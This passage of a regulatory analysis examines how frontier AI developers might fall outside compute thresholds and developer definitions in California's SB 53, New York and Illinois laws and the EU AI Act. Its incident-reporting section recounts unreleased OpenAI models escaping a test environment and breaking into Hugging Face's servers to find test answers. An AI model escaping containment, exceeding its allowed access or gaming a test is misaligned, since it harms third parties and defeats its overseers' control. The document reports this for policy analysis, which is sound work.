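Anthropic has already built frontier models below the American threshold. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. "In many cases they used considerably less," he added, in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

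Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that he also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on the pace of its own research. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on social media that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

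Models below 10^26 FLOP are not "frontier models" under SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Anthropic therefore has no duty under SB 53 to publish a transparency report when it releases one, or to report incidents involving one. Many of these models probably still exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the phrase "considerably less" is too vague to confirm this.

Anthropic's disclosure also gives no total for any model, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above the threshold without contradicting the statement.

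Anthropic hasn't published its accounting method either. backslashN reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so the number isn't low simply because the company left those out. But it's still unclear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a larger model that taught a smaller one. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the only one of those uses that SB 53 clearly counts.

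In early 2025, too, a model below the 10^26 threshold was roughly as capable as one above it. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates is above 10^26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 and GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, according to 机器之心. The 3.5-point gap may mean little, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

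### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

Threshold drift depends on how quickly developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They built a statistical scale that rates both the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks, so they could compare models from different years that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Their method assumes nothing about how capability grows with time or compute.

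If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and efficiency improves sixfold a year, then:

compute needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

The table compares this with the older estimate from the first section, a doubling every nine months.

| Time since the capability took 10^26 FLOP | Efficiency doubles every nine months | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
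| 2 years | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Time until it takes less than 10^25 | 30 months | 15 months |

At the faster rate, a capability that required exactly the threshold amount of compute when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would require a sixth as much by January 2027, when California's first review of the definitions is due. By April 2027, the compute required would fall below the European threshold too.

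The calculation tracks one fixed capability, but the frontier keeps moving. If developers used all their efficiency gains for larger training runs, the newest models would stay above the threshold and only older capabilities would drop below it. Forecasters had reason to expect much larger runs. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Anthropic had told Mollick that its future models would be "much bigger" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some probably are much bigger, but most of its 2026 releases were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

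The sixfold rate also may not hold at every scale. Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a new design improves efficiency fourfold at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10^20. A developer moving from 10^26 to 10^25 would probably keep most of the benefit of such methods, but the bottom rows of the table, which go down to 10^23, are less reliable.

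### How much AI speeds up the research

AI models now do some of the work that makes training more efficient. The best outside evidence comes from the evaluation group METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

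That estimate rests on Anthropic's capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduces the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can't check most of their reasons because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

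Doubling the pace of overall progress requires more than doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in method that get more capability from each operation. If compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers must provide all of the speedup. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they would have to grow roughly two to three times as fast.

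Suppose training compute triples and methods improve sixfold in a normal year, so that their product grows 18-fold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, and the product would grow 18 × 18 = 324-fold. If compute still only triples, methods must improve 108-fold. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about six months instead of 15.

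This illustrates how sensitive the result is. It is not a forecast, and 108-fold is probably too high. Nesov guesses that the new pre-training methods of 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. His figure leaves out improvements in reinforcement learning, which may be large, but the gap between the two numbers shows how little outsiders know.

Others doubt that AI deserves most of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments. He uses a model in which:

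research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, tripling labour alone, whether human or AI, raises progress about 1.8-fold, while tripling both labour and research compute triples it. After allowing for the extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that Anthropic may simply have got its jump from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or so later than OpenAI. OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused that jump.

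Tadepalli's objection matters for the thresholds even if AI's share is smaller than METR thinks. Companies use research compute for experiments that reduce the compute needed for the final run, and SB 53 counts the compute used in the final run and later modifications. A company can therefore greatly increase its total compute while the amount counted toward the law's threshold falls.

OpenAI's progress has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses data published by OpenAI to show that its models' pre-training error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The drop in error doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. A commenter from METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks efficiency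 gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

METR measured how fast capability grew, not whether anyone used AI to stay below a legal threshold. The growth it found makes the engineering form of AI-assisted arbitrage more feasible, but we would expect the same growth if companies weren't trying to avoid SB 53.

### Further training of an existing model

General efficiency gains help every developer, but some techniques specifically move computing out of the total that a law counts. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined several of these techniques and proposed a counting rule for each. They wrote before SB 53, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force, so some of the gaps they found have since closed. They also caution that their estimates of the compute savings come from experiments that weren't designed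 to measure them.

The simplest technique is to stop pre-training below the threshold and continue with fine-tuning. Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning compute counted toward the threshold, so a developer might have built a model well above 10^26 FLOP in two stages without having to report it. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning begins to improve a language model's general performance measurably, by about 2 percent, once it uses 14.4 percent as much compute as the original training. They proposed counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute.

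Their rule would also have left a gap, because a developer could pre-train with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, add 14 percent in fine-tuning and reach 1.13 × 10^26 FLOP without any of the fine-tuning being counted. Banks used a similar cut-off when they kept the terms of their guarantees to conduits under one year.

SB 53 avoids this problem by counting all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning before deployment. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A smaller modification can still change a model's capabilities, especially in a narrow field.

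Counting the compute used after pre-training has become more important since 2024. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pre-training error but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Most of that rise must have come from later training. Lawmakers were therefore right to count it, against Heim and Koessler's advice.

### Distillation

A model distilled from a larger one gets much of the larger model's ability with much less compute than it would need to learn the same things from ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and other ways of reusing a model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten.

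In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Zach Harned, a lawyer at the firm Fenwick, describes how a company could use distillation to stay below the EU AI Act's compute threshold. The company trains a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP but never sells or uses it in the EU, where the Act applies only to systems on the market or in service. It then distils a nearly equal student model with less than 10^25 FLOP and sells that. Harned adds that the plan might fail because the Act lets officials judge a model's capabilities by benchmarks and other technical tools as well as by compute.

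The result under either law depends on which parts of the process count. Suppose a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of training text. Writing text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this uses:

2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP

A student with 100 billion active parameters then trains on that text, at six operations per parameter for each token:

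6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The AI Act counts synthetic data generation, so the European total is 1.3 × 10^25 operations and the student model is presumed to pose systemic risk. If California's "original training run" covers only the student's own training, the total there is 3 × 10^24 operations, about 3 percent of California's threshold. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher model, which could be a hundred times larger.

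Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to ten times when they count compute for reused models. Multiplying the student's compute by ten would bring it to 3 × 10^25, still below the American threshold. A stricter rule would add the teacher's training compute to the student's, but it would classify almost any small model with a large teacher as a frontier model, including weak models used for customer service.

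A company that trains its own teacher above 10^26 FLOP is still covered by SB 53. The teacher is a frontier model even if nobody outside the company uses it, so the company is a frontier developer, and if it is large it must still have a safety framework and report on risks from internal use. It avoids having to produce a transparency report for the student or report incidents involving it. A company that distills another developer's model gains more, because it may never train anything above the threshold.

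### Building on earlier models

Developers can also start from a model they already have. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss "kickstarting", in which an existing model guides the early training of a new one, and "reincarnation", in which a new model reuses the results of earlier training. In "model expansion", a developer enlarges a trained model, for example by adding parameters, and then continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute.

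A 20 percent saving would cut the compute for a model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch to 9.6 × 10^25, just below the American threshold. A 76 percent saving would cut it to 2.9 × 10^25.

The obvious way to count compute is to add up all the training that led to the final model. SB 53 already does much of this, because enlarging a model and training it further would very probably count as a "material modification". The AI Act refers to "cumulative" computation, which suggests the same approach. Neither text explicitly addresses kickstarting, in which the new model has its own training run and the old model only guides it.

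Adding up the compute from every stage stops a developer from hiding some of it, but a model can still stay below the threshold if expansion reduces the total, for example to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose that regulators adjust the total for the 20 to 76 percent of compute that expansion saves.

Compute thresholds are harder to apply when developers combine several models. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers connected six openly available models so that each could use the others' answers. Together, the models beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, on a test of how well models follow instructions. Each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and Harned considered it unclear how the rules would treat the combination. Developers can also merge parts of different models into one. A regulator could add up the training compute of all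 the components, but some might come from developers who have never published a figure.

### More computing per answer

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it work longer on each problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference compute can usually match one trained with about 100 times more compute. In mathematics and coding, they report that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26.

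The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found a similar effect when recent models were tested as agents. Raising the limit on how much computing an agent could use changed both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve.

Whether it makes sense to use less compute in training and more for each answer depends on how heavily the model is used. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 10^15 FLOP, roughly what a model with 100 billion active parameters needs to process 5,000 tokens. Replacing a 10^26 FLOP training run with a 10^24 FLOP one saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If each answer then takes 1,000 times as much compute, about 100 million answers would use up the saving. A popular chatbot would pass that number quickly. A company that used the model only for its own research, or sold it to a few clients with very hard problems, might never reach it.

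Inference is the largest gap in the current compute counts. SB 53 leaves it out, and the AI Act counts only compute used to improve a model before deployment. Some inference still counts indirectly, such as the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, which are part of its training.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that regulators use the exchange rate above to account for inference. Under such a rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as a 10^26 model if its developer ran it with 1,000 times the usual inference. But unlike training compute, inference varies with every question, and customers can often choose how long the model works. The rule would therefore have to specify a setting, such as the highest one the developer offers or uses internally. An open model that anyone can download may have no highest setting.

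### Correcting the count for efficiency

Several of these proposals replace the compute a developer actually used with an estimate of what it would have needed without the technique. The estimate tracks capability more closely, but a company could no longer calculate it from its own records, which is the main advantage of counting compute. Regulators would need to set a correction factor for each technique and revise it as the technique improved. Basel I's credit conversion factors had the same weakness, and banks set up conduits to exploit the one that regulators had set at zero.

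It would also be odd to correct for distillation but not for better algorithms in general, which save more compute over time. California considered a broader correction in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos note that an early draft of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final bill replaced that test with fixed thresholds for compute and cost. The draft wording would have continued to cover models of the same capability as training them took less compute, but developers would have been less certain whether the law applied to them.

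### Drift or deliberate avoidance

Gains in training efficiency alone are more than enough to explain why strong models now fall below 10^26 FLOP. The threshold dates from Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. If efficiency improved sixfold a year after that, a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2026 achieved what would have taken about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 methods, almost 200 times the threshold. Even if efficiency doubled only every nine months, the equivalent is 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 14 times the threshold.

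Anthropic's description also fits drift better than deliberate avoidance. With the same methods, less compute usually means a weaker model, so a company that wanted only to avoid the law would stop just under the threshold. Anthropic's model used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that something else determined how much compute it used. Developers already have commercial reasons to save compute. Anthropic also announced that the model fell below the threshold, and it has called since June for a lower threshold of 10^25, according to 机器之心. A company relying on the gap would have little reason to do either.

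Deliberate avoidance could explain some cases, most plausibly models that would otherwise have ended up slightly above the threshold. Developers can no longer use fine-tuning to avoid the rules in California or the EU, so their main options are distillation and heavier use of inference. Both are already standard practice for other reasons, so a developer could use them to avoid the law without doing anything unusual. No public evidence shows that any developer has done this, and based on what is known so far, nearly all of the shortfall is probably drift rather than deliberate avoidance.

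An outsider would have trouble proving otherwise. Economists could see American banks bunching below $10 billion in assets because banks publish their totals every quarter. A similar test for AI would need a compute total for each model, accurate to within a few percent near the threshold. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26, which would make his estimate at least three times too high for them. Outside estimates often start from the number and type of chips, and the same chip can perform two or more times as many operations per second when it uses a less precise number format.

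A regulator with access to training plans could much more easily tell whether a company had cut a run to just under the threshold, because earlier versions of the plan would show the change. Records from chip owners might expose a company that evaded the threshold by splitting a run across scattered sites to hide its size. But a developer that has never crossed 10^26 FLOP has no duties under SB 53, so California would have to get the evidence from companies that the law doesn't require to send it anything.

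## Can companies stay outside the definitions of who is regulated?

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP may still have few duties under California's SB 53, because most of the law's duties apply only to companies with high revenue. EU law has no revenue test, but its duties for general-purpose models generally start only when a company puts a model on the EU market. A developer could therefore face fewer rules by changing its finances, corporate structure or release plans, without changing the model.

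### A rich laboratory with little revenue

SB 53's test for a "large frontier developer" counts gross revenue, which doesn't include money from investors. Suppose a laboratory has raised $4 billion from investors, had $60 million in gross revenue last year and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how the text passed by the California Legislature applies to this laboratory.

| SB 53 provision | Applies to the laboratory? |
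|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about the model on release | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation, and tell them their rights | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments on release | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
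| Run an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | No |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No |

The public can't tell from the basic facts how dangerous the model is. Without the civil penalty, the whistleblower rules have the most force, because employees can go to court themselves and recover their legal fees if they win.

The upper tier is meant for well-resourced developers. A laboratory with $4 billion is clearly one even if its revenue is low, so revenue is a poor proxy for resources here. The low revenue needn't be deliberate, since a company that does research before it sells anything will have little revenue.

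The test is also based on the preceding calendar year. If the laboratory starts selling its model in January 2027 and earns $3 billion by December, it becomes a large developer only on January 1, 2028. If it had launched in late 2026 and passed $500 million by the end of that year, it would have become one on January 1, 2027. The delay lets a company know its status at the start of each year, but it also means the laboratory would have only the basic duties for most of 2027, while its frontier model was widely used. Illinois gives a newly large developer at least another 90 days before its audit duty begins.

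New York's original RAISE Act would probably have covered this laboratory. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, which covers fewer developers, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

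### Subsidiaries, spin-offs and joint ventures

All three states add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own. An affiliate is any person or company that directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A large technology company therefore can't escape the upper tier by moving its AI research into a new subsidiary with no revenue.

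A true spin-off, in which the parent hands the subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders, is harder to classify. The two companies remain affiliates if one founder holds most of the votes in both. If ownership is widely spread, probably nobody controls both, and the new company starts with only its own revenue. The parent could keep much of the commercial benefit through contracts, such as an exclusive licence to the model in return for chips. Banks used similar arrangements to keep the risks and profits of legally separate conduits. A court might treat such contracts as indirect control, but SB 53 doesn't define control. It also doesn't specify whether a company that separated in June must still count its former parent's revenue from the year before.

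Two rich companies might form a joint venture in which each owns half of the laboratory that trains the model, so that neither clearly controls it. The states treat this case differently, as the table shows. The table draws on texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, and the Illinois text is the version the state Senate engrossed.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
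|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "person" | not defined in the act | includes joint ventures and groups "acting in concert" | same as New York |
| Large developers must disclose their owners | no | yes, at least every two years | yes, at least every year |
| Outside access that doesn't count as deployment | for development or evaluation | same as California | also for research |
| Exemption for universities | none | academic research at accredited New York institutions | none |

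New York and Illinois could treat the venture and its two owners as one person and count all their revenue. California's Attorney General could argue for the same result, since courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, but the argument would have less support in the text. The disclosure rules would help officials trace a private company's owners down to a 5 percent stake, but only large developers have to file, so a venture that escaped the revenue test would not have to disclose its owners.

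SB 53 may have a further gap, because the affiliate clause adds up revenue but not computing. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to a second, which adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP makes it a frontier model, but neither company used more than the threshold of 10^26 itself. Under a literal reading, there would be a frontier model but no frontier developer. A court might avoid that result by reading the act to count the first company's computing towards the second's total. Illinois's wording fits that reading better, because it doesn't require the developer to have used all the computing itself.

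A developer might use a spin-off, a joint venture or a split training run to escape a frontier AI law, but there is no public case of this happening.

### Who is the provider in Europe?

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The provider's revenue and where it is headquartered don't matter. Because the definition includes commissioned models, a company that sells a model under its own brand is the provider even if a spin-off trained it. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, according to Freshfields.

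The split training run has a different result in Europe. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The original model in the example took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is 3 × 10^25. The second company used 2 × 10^25, so it isn't a provider, even though that is twice the 10^25 FLOP that would create a presumption of systemic risk for a new model. The first company remains responsible for the original.

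If a company modifies a model with systemic risk and can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If it knows the original took much more than 10^25, the threshold is a third of that larger figure, so the same modification can leave it with fewer duties.

A developer can't use the one-third rule to avoid duties for its own later training. That training remains part of the same model, even when another company does it on the developer's behalf, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The rule helps only independent modifiers. A modifier that passes the limit usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's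 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A company could also never release its best model and use it to design the next one.

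The American laws partly cover this by imposing duties on large developers' internal use of their models. But a developer of any size must publish a transparency report only when it makes the model available to a third party. If the laboratory with $60 million of revenue never released its model, it would not have to publish anything about it, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

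The European position is less certain. The EU AI Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models "on the market", and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital adds that the duties shouldn't apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission reads this to mean that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to such a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

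Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the Act covers most serious internal use. He argues mainly that a model needs tools, permissions and other software to do useful work, and that these turn it into an "AI system". Under the same recital, a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would oddly make the Act cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

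The second argument is persuasive as policy, but the first depends on a link to Europe. A developer that uses its model only in California doesn't use it "in the Union" unless European staff work with the system or its output. Pistillo himself calls the question open.

### Research and testing

One of the AI Act's two research exemptions covers models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, because a recital treats product-oriented research differently. He compares the exemption to one in the EU's chemicals law, which frees small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions from some of that law's rules. By analogy, the AI Act would exempt a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that improves the company's training methods.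 The boundary is blurry, since a method that began as pure science can end up in the next product. A company could exploit that by describing its internal research model as scientific.

The other exemption covers "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. It became important in the summer of 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and a similar incident involved Anthropic. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such testing, but others point out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

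The Commission told MLex that internal use such as this testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers will have to update the Act if the exemption covers the incidents.

Regulators have acted while this question is still open. The European Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Euronews report. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The Commission was still assessing the companies'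 replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The incidents are documented, but they aren't evidence of arbitrage. Developers have good reasons to test models before release, and nothing suggests that either company kept a model in testing to avoid the Act. If the exemption applies, the rule is too narrow. The gap is probably widest for models that never reach the market, because providers of systemic-risk models must manage risks over a model's whole life, including development before release.

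### Choosing where to release a model

Moving its headquarters does little to help a company avoid the three state laws. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

Keeping the model itself out of a jurisdiction can work better. New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas. Illinois has a similar limit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer can likewise avoid the EU's rules by offering a model, and using it internally, only outside the EU.

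A developer that withholds a model from a jurisdiction loses its customers there, which makes this unattractive for a popular product. The loss is smaller for an internal research model or one with a few large clients. Whether withholding a model is arbitrage depends on the kind of danger it poses. Europeans who can't use a chatbot are protected from its bad advice, but someone on another continent could still use the model to launch a cyberattack against them.

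The nearest documented case concerns regulators' access to a model. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes how, in May 2026, the EU was pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos while OpenAI offered access to a new model. In July, The Next Web reported that the AI Office was still struggling to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The office depended on companies volunteering at that time, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, and the Commission could not enforce the relevant duties until August 2. Officials could therefore learn little about a model that a company chose not to share, though these reports don't establish that Anthropic limited access to avoid the AI Act.

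### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes that frontier AI laws apply to companies based on characteristics of the company rather than on what it took to train a single model. Ball has since worked at the White House's science office and is now at OpenAI.

Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also suggest a trigger that counts only spending on computing, or one that combines spending with a compute threshold. Because the sample trigger includes planned spending, it would cover the laboratory with $60 million of revenue as soon as the laboratory planned to spend more than $1 billion in the current year, without the delay in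 SB 53's revenue test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company's spending to change more slowly than its models do. Spending is also harder to shrink than training compute. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year, of which $200 million pays for the final training run of its main model and the rest for staff, data and experiments. If better methods cut the cost of the final run sixfold, to about $33 million, the model may drop below a compute threshold, but the company's total spending falls only to $1.83 billion. To get below $1 billion, it would have to give up almost half its research, which would probably slow its progress and so reduce the risk as well.

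A spending test also avoids some difficult decisions about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model's training compute should include synthetic data, or the work repeated when a run fails and restarts. They also ask whether a small model should count as a frontier model if a larger one discovered its design. A spending test treats all of this as research cost, which nobody has to assign to a particular model. The duties that follow from the test can also cover dangers that aren't specific to one model, such as a spy stealing the company's training methods.

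They discuss the objection that a company could divide its research among several legal entities, each below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such structures, for example with the common control tests in banking law. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. The first reply works for subsidiaries, but less well for joint ventures and partners tied only by contract. The second is weaker, because a scheme can be obvious and still lawful. Banks' conduits were public knowledge, and regulators still took years to close the gap.

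Accounting choices are a harder problem. A company that rents chips pays for them as it uses them, while one that buys them may spread the cost over several years. An investor might also supply computing in exchange for shares, with little cash paid. The sample wording doesn't specify how to value the computing in these cases, so a statute would need detailed accounting rules. Companies could also keep their spending just below $1 billion, as American banks kept their assets just below $10 billion.

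The proposal is weakest against small companies with strong models. A developer that distils a larger model might spend only $100 million a year and still build something dangerous, and falling training costs will make this easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if developers far behind the frontier can build dangerous systems. They think it would still be needed for the leading companies, whose systems would pose risks of their own. To limit the harm from the many other developers' systems, they suggest making critical infrastructure harder to attack, but they admit that they don't have "any very good answer" on how to regulate those systems.

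## Why did serious AI incidents fall outside the reporting rules?

A company can be a regulated developer and still have no duty to report a serious incident. OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer under SB 53, since it earns far more than $500 million a year and, by Epoch AI's estimate, trained GPT-4.5 with more than 10^26 FLOP. But when its models broke into another company's servers in July 2026, the California office that receives incident reports said the event did not meet the law's threshold.

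### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, without some of the safeguards on its public products. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California Assembly background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model were responsible. The models obtained some private data, but the incident caused no known injuries and little financial loss.

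### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents". The table lists the four categories, taken from AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and compares each with the facts.

| Category | Harm required | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
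| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Far below this level |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Doubtful |

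Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, reviewed these categories soon after OpenAI's announcement in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that the first three didn't apply because they all require actual harm.

The second category nearly covers what happened. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct by a model, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's models did both. But the definition also requires harm on a scale that a break-in at one company would rarely cause, even though the act counts damage to intangible property.

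Under the third category, an injury to one person is enough. If the same models had broken into a hospital's network and a patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would have had a much clearer duty to report, even though its safeguards would have failed in exactly the same way. Whether the state hears about a loss of control depends partly on which computers the model reaches.

### Why the deception category was doubtful

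The fourth category was the only one that could have applied, and an incident must meet all three of its conditions.

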